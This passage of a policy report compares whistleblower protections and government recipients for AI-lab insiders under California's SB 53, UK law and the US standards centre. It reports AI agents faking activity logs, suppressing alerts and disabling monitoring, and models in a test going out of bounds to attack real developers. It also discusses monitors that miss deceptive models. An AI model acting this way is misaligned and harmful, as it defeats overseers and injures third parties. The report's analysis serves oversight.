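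The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) criticises these limits in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. On a literal reading, a danger that would kill 49 people falls outside the definition. So might one that would kill hundreds in separate events, because no single incident would meet the threshold. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out is also excluded, however much damage it does. LawAI contrasts the definition with New York's whistleblower law, which covers a significant danger to even one person.

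California's threshold keeps the law focused on disasters, which ordinary product-safety law was not designed to prevent. But it also means an engineer has to estimate a death toll before knowing whether a report is protected. The legal standard makes this somewhat easier, since the engineer needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists and can turn out to be wrong.

### Which insiders the law protects

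Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects every employee, but only for reporting a suspected violation of law. Before SB 53, most of what worries AI researchers was legal, so the section gave them little protection. SB 53 made it unlawful for a large developer to hide a critical safety incident, depart from its own safety framework, or mislead the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. The section now protects any employee who reports these violations.

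The violation, however, is the company's failure to report the incident on time, not the incident itself. Someone who goes to the state on the fifth day, while the company still has ten days left to report, may be describing conduct that is still lawful.

SB 53 also protects "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. The Act defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks that most staff whose work relates to safety probably qualify, but that a court could read the phrase much more narrowly. A broad reading could include the whole information-security department, since the Labor Code's definition of a critical safety incident includes the theft of model weights that causes a loss of property. A narrow reading might cover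 only the members of the safety team who work on catastrophic risk.

| Insider | Reporting a violation of law | Reporting a catastrophic risk where no law is broken |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected if made to any government agency, including OES, or to a responsible person in the company | Protected if made to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person in the company, but not to OES |
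| Other employee | Protected on the same terms | Not protected |
| Contractor, volunteer or outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |

SB 53 does not list OES as a recipient for covered employees' warnings about catastrophic risk, and section 1102.5 helps only if the warning also reveals a violation. A safety researcher worried about a coming disaster might use the OES portal without realizing this, because the portal is open to everyone and covers AI disasters.

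An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, but legislators removed them in September 2025. According to LawAI, evaluation companies also get no protection, even for taking part in a government investigation. A contractor who works full-time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that they are really an employee, but a volunteer tester such as Nathan Labenz could not make that argument.

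Whether SB 53 applies also depends on how much computing power the employer has used, so an employee of a company below the threshold for a frontier developer has no SB 53 violation to report. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that had publicly crossed that threshold, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer. Other companies have probably crossed the threshold since, but developers rarely publish how much computing power they use.

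The state's Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, which LawAI calls meagre beside the $1 million maximum for breaches of SB 53's reporting rules. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, points out that employees can also sue, and this is the more serious threat to a company. An employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge can issue an injunction while the case continues, taking into account whether colleagues might otherwise stay quiet, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

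SB 53 also prohibits frontier developers from entering contracts that would prevent covered employees from making these disclosures. This gives those employees much of the protection against nondisclosure agreements that trade-secret immunity does not provide.

### What the state can do with a report

SB 53 exempts incident reports to OES, companies' assessments of internal use, and covered employees' disclosures from the California Public Records Act, so members of the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The exemption does not list reports of violations from other employees, but a separate rule in the Records Act lets the state withhold complaints to the attorney general or OES.

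The attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send an incident report or an employee's disclosure to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. CalMatters (2025) reported that these copies may leave out whatever companies characterise as trade secrets. Before sending a report on, the two offices must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but not the risk to the employee. This seems to be an oversight, because the Act does protect "confidentiality of a covered employee" in the attorney general's annual summary. Either office could therefore legally forward a disclosure with the employee's name on it, which the AI Office in Brussels has promised not to do without consent.

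Section 1102.7 requires the attorney general, and any agency that receives a referral, to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential, so LawAI's guide goes too far in describing the outside channels as having no confidentiality requirement. But this duty applies during the "initial review" of a call, and the section does not extend it to any investigation that follows. OES's page describes submissions as confidential without explaining what that means in practice. The Act does require OES to restrict reports about the internal use of models to staff who need to see them. That rule appears in a passage about companies' own assessments, but its wording is broad enough to cover an employee's report of an internal incident.

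Neither office has to reply to a source by any deadline, and the Act gives OES no way to question someone who wants to stay anonymous. Large developers, by contrast, must run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees and give each person who uses it a monthly update. LawAI warns that companies can probably work out who wrote an internal report and that the law does not explicitly stop them from trying.

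### Staff and powers

The clearest public sign of AI expertise in either office is Michael Chen's move from the University of Oxford to OES. He had earlier co-written *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53. It describes how to sort incident information as a choice California still has to make, which suggests that OES had no settled method when the report was written. There is even less public evidence of technical staff in the attorney general's office, although it can hire outside experts for a case.

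SB 53 gives OES no power to demand logs, inspect a model or order a company to change anything. If OES suspects that a company has concealed something, it can pass the matter to the attorney general, who can issue subpoenas and sue large developers for up to $1 million per violation. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act.

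California may soon have much stronger powers. In August 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to those that companies must report (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting proposals include mandatory independent testing during training, the authority to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, and the power to cap recursive self-improvement (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). All of them need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on a bill, according to *Newsom's AI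 Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of official press releases.

### The record since January 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the first public test of the new law, and OES decided the law did not apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. An OES spokesperson later said that SB 53 was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

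OES was clearly right about the categories that require someone to have come to harm. The deception category is more debatable. METR later found that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The Act excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. OES could still have concluded that the breach did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. But METR did not publish its findings until late August, so Snow probably gave the state's view without them. An insider could have supplied the logs earlier, and could also have described what METR had agreed not to examine, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how the company responded to the first warnings.

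At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders have little way to check, because the reports are confidential. Starting in January 2027, OES must send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for covered employees' disclosures. The summaries may understate how many tips the state receives, because OES can leave public reports unreviewed and the attorney general's summary excludes disclosures from employees who are not covered.

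The attorney general, Rob Bonta, took a more active approach to the breach. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* dates the start of his investigation to September 2026. He served a subpoena at the end of that month and announced it in the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

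The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to Bonta's summary in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes the main claims as deceptive promises about safety and public nuisance, a long-standing doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and take away the profits from the practices he calls risky. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and will keep sharing information with his office.

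The suit is encouraging for insiders because it suggests that the attorney general will pursue a technical case against a powerful company and seek remedies well beyond SB 53's fines. It tells them much less about how the office handles tips, because OpenAI had announced the breach itself and the complaint cites the company's own published reports. One of these, from October, disclosed that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That behavior resembles SB 53's deception category more closely than the July breach does, but the public cannot tell whether OpenAI also reported it to OES.

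### New York, Illinois and federal law

Similar laws will take effect in New York and Illinois on 1 January 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's law, SB 315, goes further on verification by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

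Neither state could handle a disclosure under these laws today, because the laws do not yet impose duties on any company, so an insider has no violation to report. A contractor with a safety concern is nonetheless better off in New York than in California. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower statute covers contractors as well as employees, and covers dangers to public health and safety even when no law is broken. But until January, New York has no authority with a mandate over frontier AI to receive the report.

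No federal measure has displaced any of these state laws. The United States has no comprehensive AI statute, and the safety framework President Trump laid out in the autumn relies on companies to regulate themselves. But SB 53 yields to any federal law that preempts it and to federal contracts that strictly conflict with it, which could matter to employees on government projects. OES can also accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own.

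### Applying the two test disclosures

In the concealed incident, the missing report and the false statement both appear to violate SB 53. The engineer can report them to either office with protection, whether or not the engineer is a covered employee, and the trade-secret immunity should also apply.

The company's best defence would be that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, because gaining access to a store of training data does not by itself endanger 50 people. To rebut this, the state would need an expert to explain why a model that learns to evade its monitor is more dangerous than the damage it did would suggest. Even if the defence succeeded, the false statement would remain a separate violation. SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith, but good faith would be hard to claim if a message thread showed a manager deciding against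 reporting.

The attorney general is the better recipient, because OES could leave the report unread and could not obtain the missing logs. A phone hotline is a poor way to deliver transcripts, so the engineer might approach the attorney general's office through a lawyer and ask for a written promise of confidentiality first. The attorney general could protect the engineer by subpoenaing every internal review of a monitoring failure since January, not only the review of this one. The fines for the two violations would total at most $2 million, or 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer. A deception claim like the one against OpenAI would be a greater threat.

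In the lawful danger case, protection depends much more on who makes the disclosure. The four people who wrote the memo work on the safety team and are almost certainly covered employees. The research engineer who shares their fears may not be, and would then have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. One of the four could go to the attorney general, but the company would argue that a danger from a model that does not yet exist is not "specific", and the memo gives no estimate of deaths or damage. Sending the same memo to OES would forfeit the protection.

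LawAI doubts that the attorney general has a clear mandate to act where no one has broken the law. The suit against OpenAI may change that, because a public nuisance claim does not require a breach of SB 53. But no court has yet accepted the theory for AI development, and Bonta brought his case after models had broken into another company. It would be far harder to persuade a judge to stop a planned training run within six weeks when competent researchers disagree about the danger. The proposed power to cap recursive self-improvement would fit this case well if the Legislature enacted it. For now, the attorney general could question the company and hope that it slowed down voluntarily.

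The training plan itself would still be risky to hand over. SB 53 restricts the company's contracts and its treatment of covered employees but gives no immunity from trade-secret claims, and the federal immunity requires a suspected violation. A suspected violation could eventually arise from the company's own reporting duties. Using AI agents to choose training tasks and rewrite training code is internal use of a model, and the memo is arguably an assessment of the catastrophic risk from that use. If so, the company has to summarise the memo for OES, and on the usual three-month schedule the summary would be due before the training run ends. An employee who learned that the company had left the memo out would have a suspected violation to report, with the protection of section 1102.5 and the federal trade-secret immunity.

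## The UK AI Security Institute and the UK's list of approved recipients

The UK's AI Security Institute employs some of the most experienced model testers in any government, while California has few people who could interpret an evaluation log. But unlike California, which can sue a company, the institute cannot compel a company to do anything. British whistleblowing law also does not list the institute as an official recipient, so a British worker who sends it evidence has to meet a harder legal test than one who writes to a listed regulator that knows much less about AI.

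### A research team inside a ministry

The government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government now has a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so the institute's parent ministry may have changed. In either case, its staff are civil servants, so a disclosure to them is a disclosure to the government.

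The institute has close links to the prime minister's office. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), Leung, the institute's former chief technology officer, also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September. The institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November. An urgent warning could therefore reach the top of government quickly, although this may not reassure an insider who thinks ministers are too friendly with AI companies.

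In 2025 the institute had a budget of about £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the state's AI supercomputers. Its staff include former employees of OpenAI and Google, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Their experience would help them interpret internal documents, but an insider might reasonably wonder whether the official reading a disclosure used to work with the people it names.

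Companies give the AI Security Institute access to their models by agreement. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations", and it has a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. Anthropic gave it a version of Claude Opus 4.5 before release, and developers let it switch off safety filters that ordinary customers cannot change.

The companies can also withdraw this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on the goodwill of the leading developers. Foreign governments can also interrupt access. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before releasing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not separate foreign users from American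 ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls on 1 July (University of Surrey).

The AI Security Institute also cannot fine a company, demand documents or stop a training run. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group on data and AI, concluded in July that the AI Security Institute's technical capacity was world-class but disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The group wants a regulator that can compel access and set conditions for release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in British regulation. They include the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop dangerous activity,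 and protection for whistleblowers.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best public evidence of how the institute handles a sensitive finding. Staff ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and turning off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which the maintainer refused.

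The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic leaving a test machine on 28 July. Within about an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all the runs with automated scanning and expert reading. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, they also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour. Before publishing its account on 4 August, the institute alerted GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted others who had been affected. It said it intended to have METR carry out an independent review.

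In its account, the institute acknowledged its own mistakes. Some instructions had wrongly led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going out of bounds. The institute had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran, and it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also admitted that it could not tell when the agent understood that its targets were real.

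The institute published a follow-up study in October 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model did not attack less often, although when asked separately it often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

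Anthropic cooperated throughout. It first responded that the incident showed the need for a wider discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely, as reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) said at the end of August that the company was analysing the incident in depth. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

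Assessing an insider's evidence of a deceptive model would require similar work. The institute's researchers reviewed every run, then replayed the scenario with a change in what the model was told about its target. The institute has also tested for a related problem, whether models sabotage safety research inside an AI company (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). It acknowledged that these tests might miss a capable model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success.

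But the institute already had the model and the test environment in July, and there was no source to protect. There is no public record of the institute handling a tip from an insider. Its home page has a general contact link but no visible channel for whistleblowers.

### How British law ranks recipients

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 added whistleblowing rules to the Employment Rights Act 1996. To be protected, a person must first be a "worker", which covers employees, agency staff and many contractors who do the work personally. Volunteers usually don't qualify, so an unpaid model tester would probably have no protection.

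The worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. Those that matter most for AI are a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, danger to anyone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The events can take place abroad and the law broken can be foreign, so a violation of California's SB 53 counts.

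Danger to health or safety counts even if nobody has broken a law, and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. But the danger must already exist or be "likely", which makes it harder for predictions to qualify. In *Kraus v Penna*, a case about a breach of legal duty, the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted "likely" as probable, or more probable than not. A researcher who thinks a model has a 5% chance of causing a disaster might struggle to meet that standard, although they could argue that a company taking that risk is already endangering people.

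The last requirement depends on the recipient. A worker who tells their employer has nothing more to prove. They can instead tell a "prescribed person", a body or official on a list that ministers maintain, but must then reasonably believe that the matter falls within the recipient's listed remit and that the information is substantially true.

Disclosures to anyone else, including the institute, face a stricter test. The worker must still reasonably believe the information, must not be acting for personal gain, and must have acted reasonably in all the circumstances. They must also meet one of three conditions:

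- they reasonably expect their employer to punish them if they tell the employer or a prescribed person
- no prescribed person covers the matter, and they reasonably expect the employer to conceal or destroy evidence
- they have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing

The conditions do not apply if the wrongdoing or danger is "exceptionally serious", a phrase the Act does not define, but the worker must still have acted reasonably. In deciding whether they did, a tribunal considers who received the disclosure. Telling a government institute that employs experts in the subject should seem more reasonable than telling a newspaper.

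If the disclosure meets these tests, dismissing the worker for making it is automatically unfair, and the law sets no upper limit on compensation. Any contract term that would prevent such a disclosure is void. But the Act does not require a prescribed person to keep the worker's name secret or to investigate the report.

### Who is on the list

As of April 2026, the statutory list in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* (2014) included neither the institute nor the science secretary. An amendment in 2025 added the Treasury for breaches of sanctions, but nothing on AI. Another, which took effect on 2 June 2026, added recipients including the Security Industry Authority, which regulates private security firms, and the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales. The institute was probably not among the additions, since the Commons committee still counted whistleblower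 protection as a gap in November. That finding is also the closest thing to an official call for change.

Ministers could add the institute to the list by order, without a new Act. UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026) shows that they signed the latest order on 28 April and that it took effect five weeks later. Because the institute is part of a department, an order would probably name the responsible minister rather than the institute itself. The list already does this for public health, where the health secretary is the prescribed person and workers can write directly to the UK Health Security Agency.

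Unlike most prescribed persons, the institute doesn't oversee the sector it would hear about, but that doesn't strictly rule it out, since the list also includes the NSPCC, a child-protection charity. A stronger reason for caution about adding the institute is that AI companies might share less with its testers if the testers could also be collecting reports from the companies' staff.

Several bodies already on the list could take part of an AI case. The remits in this table come from the statutory list.

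| Prescribed person | Remit on the list | AI risk it could take | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Commissioner | Data protection and freedom of information law | A model that leaks personal data, or an agent that breaks into a store of it | Dangers that involve no personal data |
| Ofcom | Communications networks, broadcasting and services under the Online Safety Act | Illegal or harmful content from a chatbot that the Act covers | Models that a company uses only internally |
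| Financial Conduct Authority | Regulated financial firms, financial markets and companies with UK-listed securities | A bank's unsafe use of AI, or misleading statements to UK investors | Most frontier developers, which are neither regulated nor listed in the UK |
| Health and Safety Executive | Safety of workers and the public, in workplaces where it enforces the law | Physical danger to the public from a company's work | Ordinary offices, which local councils usually inspect |
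| Competition and Markets Authority | Competition, and sales or services that harm consumers | False safety claims about a product on sale | Research and testing before release |
| Business secretary | Fraud and other misconduct by companies, and consumer safety | A false public statement, or concealment of an incident | Technical judgement of a model |

Health and safety law comes closest to covering the dangers that AI researchers worry about most. British employers have a general duty not to expose the public to risks from their work, and inspectors can prohibit an activity that risks serious personal injury. In principle, that could include a training run. But since most AI developers work in offices, the inspector would usually come from the local council, and a council officer is unlikely to order a company to stop a training run because of a disputed memo.

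A worker can also make a disclosure to any member of the House of Commons, since the list approves MPs for every matter it covers. An MP may know no more about AI than a council inspector, but can question ministers and involve the institute.

The regulators on the list have experience handling tips. The Financial Conduct Authority received 1,375 new whistleblowing reports in the year to March 2026, 22% more than the year before, according to its *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26*. Listed bodies generally have to publish an anonymised annual report on the disclosures they receive. If ministers added the institute on the same terms, insiders could eventually see how many people had reported to it and what happened to their reports.

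### Keeping a disclosure secret

The institute is subject to the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public authority for its records. Section 41 exempts information that the authority received from someone else if a person could sue for breach of confidence over its release. This should cover a company's internal documents, because the company could sue, and it could also cover a report that the institute had promised to keep confidential. Section 43 protects trade secrets and commercial interests, but the authority must release the material if the public interest in disclosing it is greater than the public interest in withholding it. Section 40 protects personal data, including the source's name.

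A company that suspects a leak could use the Act to ask whether any of its staff had contacted the institute. Officials can refuse to confirm or deny that they hold such information if the answer itself would reveal too much. The separate exemption for criminal investigations helps regulators more than the institute, which has no power to investigate offences.

None of this governs what officials share among themselves or with other governments. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries. In 2026 the institute signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and the UK issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany. The institute also works with its US counterpart, whose records fall under American disclosure law. Data protection law and the ordinary duty of confidence limit what British officials can pass on, but the institute has no confidentiality law of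 its own comparable to Article 78 of the EU's AI Act. An insider could ask for a written promise that the material will not go to another department or country without their consent.

### The test disclosures in London

In the concealed incident, the institute's staff would be well qualified to judge from the transcripts whether the model had deceived the monitor, and to identify the logs they still needed. They would have to ask the company for those logs and for access to the unreleased model. They could protect the engineer by asking every developer they work with the same questions, and the July test would give them a routine reason to ask. If the company refused, the institute could inform ministers or its American counterpart, but it could not impose a penalty.

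It is uncertain whether the Institute would press a company it depends on. The July case is mildly encouraging, since the Institute published embarrassing findings about two partners within a week and both companies kept working with it. But those findings came from its own test, and a confidential accusation that a partner had lied to the public would strain the relationship much more.

The engineer in California would have very little protection. British employment law rarely covers people who live and work abroad. The company's failure to report the incident violates SB 53, but it is unclear whether a foreign institute counts as a "government agency" under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The federal trade-secret immunity does not cover disclosures to British officials. Another federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1831, makes it a crime to hand over trade secrets while intending or knowing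 that this will benefit a foreign government. A prosecution over a safety report seems unlikely, but the company's lawyers could still use the statute to threaten the engineer.

A colleague in the company's London office could tell the business secretary about the missing incident report and the false statement, as company misconduct. The government's guide, *Whistleblowing*, directs such reports to an intelligence team at the Insolvency Service, which mainly deals with failed companies and has no obvious expertise in AI. But because the business secretary is a prescribed person, the colleague would then meet one of the conditions for taking the same evidence to the institute. Someone who had already complained to a manager would also meet that condition.

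In the lawful danger case, British law protects the London colleague better than California law protects most employees there, because the colleague does not have to report a breach of law or work in safety. The colleague would only need a reasonable belief that the model is likely to endanger someone. The four authors' memo would help show that the belief is reasonable, even though other researchers disagree. But the memo argues that the model *could* learn to conceal its aims, and a tribunal might not consider that a likely danger to anyone.

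The institute could test the memo's main claim, that the company's monitoring would miss such a model, but only if the company let it. Since the two already work together, the institute could offer, without mentioning the memo, to do the test in the six weeks before the training run. The company could decline or start training before the results arrived.

The engineer in California would take a greater risk for the same result. No rule has been broken, so section 1102.5 does not apply, and SB 53's protection for warnings about catastrophic risk does not cover disclosures to foreign recipients. The engineer could still describe the danger without handing over the training plan, and the institute's staff know enough about how AI companies train models to ask useful questions.

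## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The center has the same basic weakness as the UK institute, because it tests models by agreement and has no power over the companies that make them. It is also much smaller, has had no permanent director since July 2026, and has moved closer to the White House. Its legal advantage for an insider in California is that its staff are federal officials, so an engineer who reports a suspected violation to them can rely on section 1102.5 and on the trade-secret immunity, which does not cover disclosures to the UK institute.

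### Three names in three years

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, after an executive order on trustworthy AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. The institute's original job was to develop benchmarks for assessing risk and promote good practice, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

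In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its priorities. According to SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

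NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the centre's current mandate. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. It is meant to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors and other covert, malicious behaviour, and represents the United States abroad in opposing regulation that the government considers burdensome.

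The mandate does not clearly cover an American model that deceives its own developer, because it mentions covert behaviour only in the passage on adversaries' systems. The words "such as" before the three examples leave some room, and the centre has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations. Still, an official who did not want to pursue a tip about deception could cite the mandate as a reason.

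### A small office without a permanent head

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. If a technical employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, this budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number is probably lower, and the story reports that staff have left.

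In April 2026 one director lost the job within days of starting. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc (2026), *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet (2026), *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and still held both jobs in November. This turnover matters to an insider because the centre's treatment of a tip would depend largely on its leadership, and a director's promise of confidentiality is less reliable if the director may leave before the company notices the leak.

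Centre officials have also begun reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more money and attention. The White House did not answer the reporters' specific questions about the arrangement.

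The same story says the centre stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed had stopped appearing. The halt was not total, since NIST's news list includes an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. It also lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out dangerous tasks, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. These last two use the centre's newest name, so they date from after the president's September order. None of the three assesses an American company's model, so they don't show an insider whether the centre is still willing to embarrass its partners.

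### How the centre learns about models

Five developers are known to have testing agreements with the centre. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's reference wiki, *US AI Safety Institute*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed after the centre became CAISI.

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. Later that year, it carried out its first joint evaluation with the UK institute, of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Government testers can learn much more this way about what a model can do than about how a company uses it internally, and they may never see a model that the company doesn't intend to release. An insider could fill this large gap, but the agreements give the centre no right to check what the insider reports.

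The executive order that led to the institute's founding also told the Commerce Department to require developers to report on their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the president and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the centre, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies should put in place for frontier models:

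- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the teams and the auditors

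The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that no one had announced a way to enforce it. Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, and that the companies were already taking some of them or had promised to.

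The six companies set dates in early December, when they agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies made these promises to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force must also produce a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to an article from the start of October (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*), so the report is due around the beginning of February.

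None of the four layers involves the centre. The company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board. A tester at the centre who wanted to know what an auditor had found would have to ask the company.

The accord will, however, increase the number of insiders. Auditors will see monitoring logs and internal reviews that few people outside the companies have seen, and some may conclude that a board is ignoring a serious problem. The accord does not fill the gap that California's whistleblower laws leave for contractors. Employees who speak frankly to an auditor may also have little protection, since an auditor is an outside firm, as METR was in Korbak's case.

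### What the centre could do with a tip

The only contact on NIST's page about the centre is for media inquiries. An older page, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, invited experts to apply for jobs, guest research posts and joint projects. An insider could write to either address, but neither is meant for evidence of wrongdoing. The insider would more likely tell an official they had met during a joint test, who might treat the tip with great care but would have to improvise.

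NIST's page on the centre describes evaluations, guidance and research, but does not mention any warning from an insider. There is no published account of the centre handling one, so the best available evidence of how it would do so is the quality of its technical work.

The centre cannot demand documents, inspect a company's systems, impose a fine or stop a training run, but the federal law on false statements gives it some indirect leverage. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, a person who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency, on a matter within its jurisdiction, faces up to five years in prison. This probably covers a developer's answers to questions the centre asks under a testing agreement. The company may refuse to answer, which would itself be informative, but an executive who denied an incident that the centre already had evidence of would be taking a serious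 risk.

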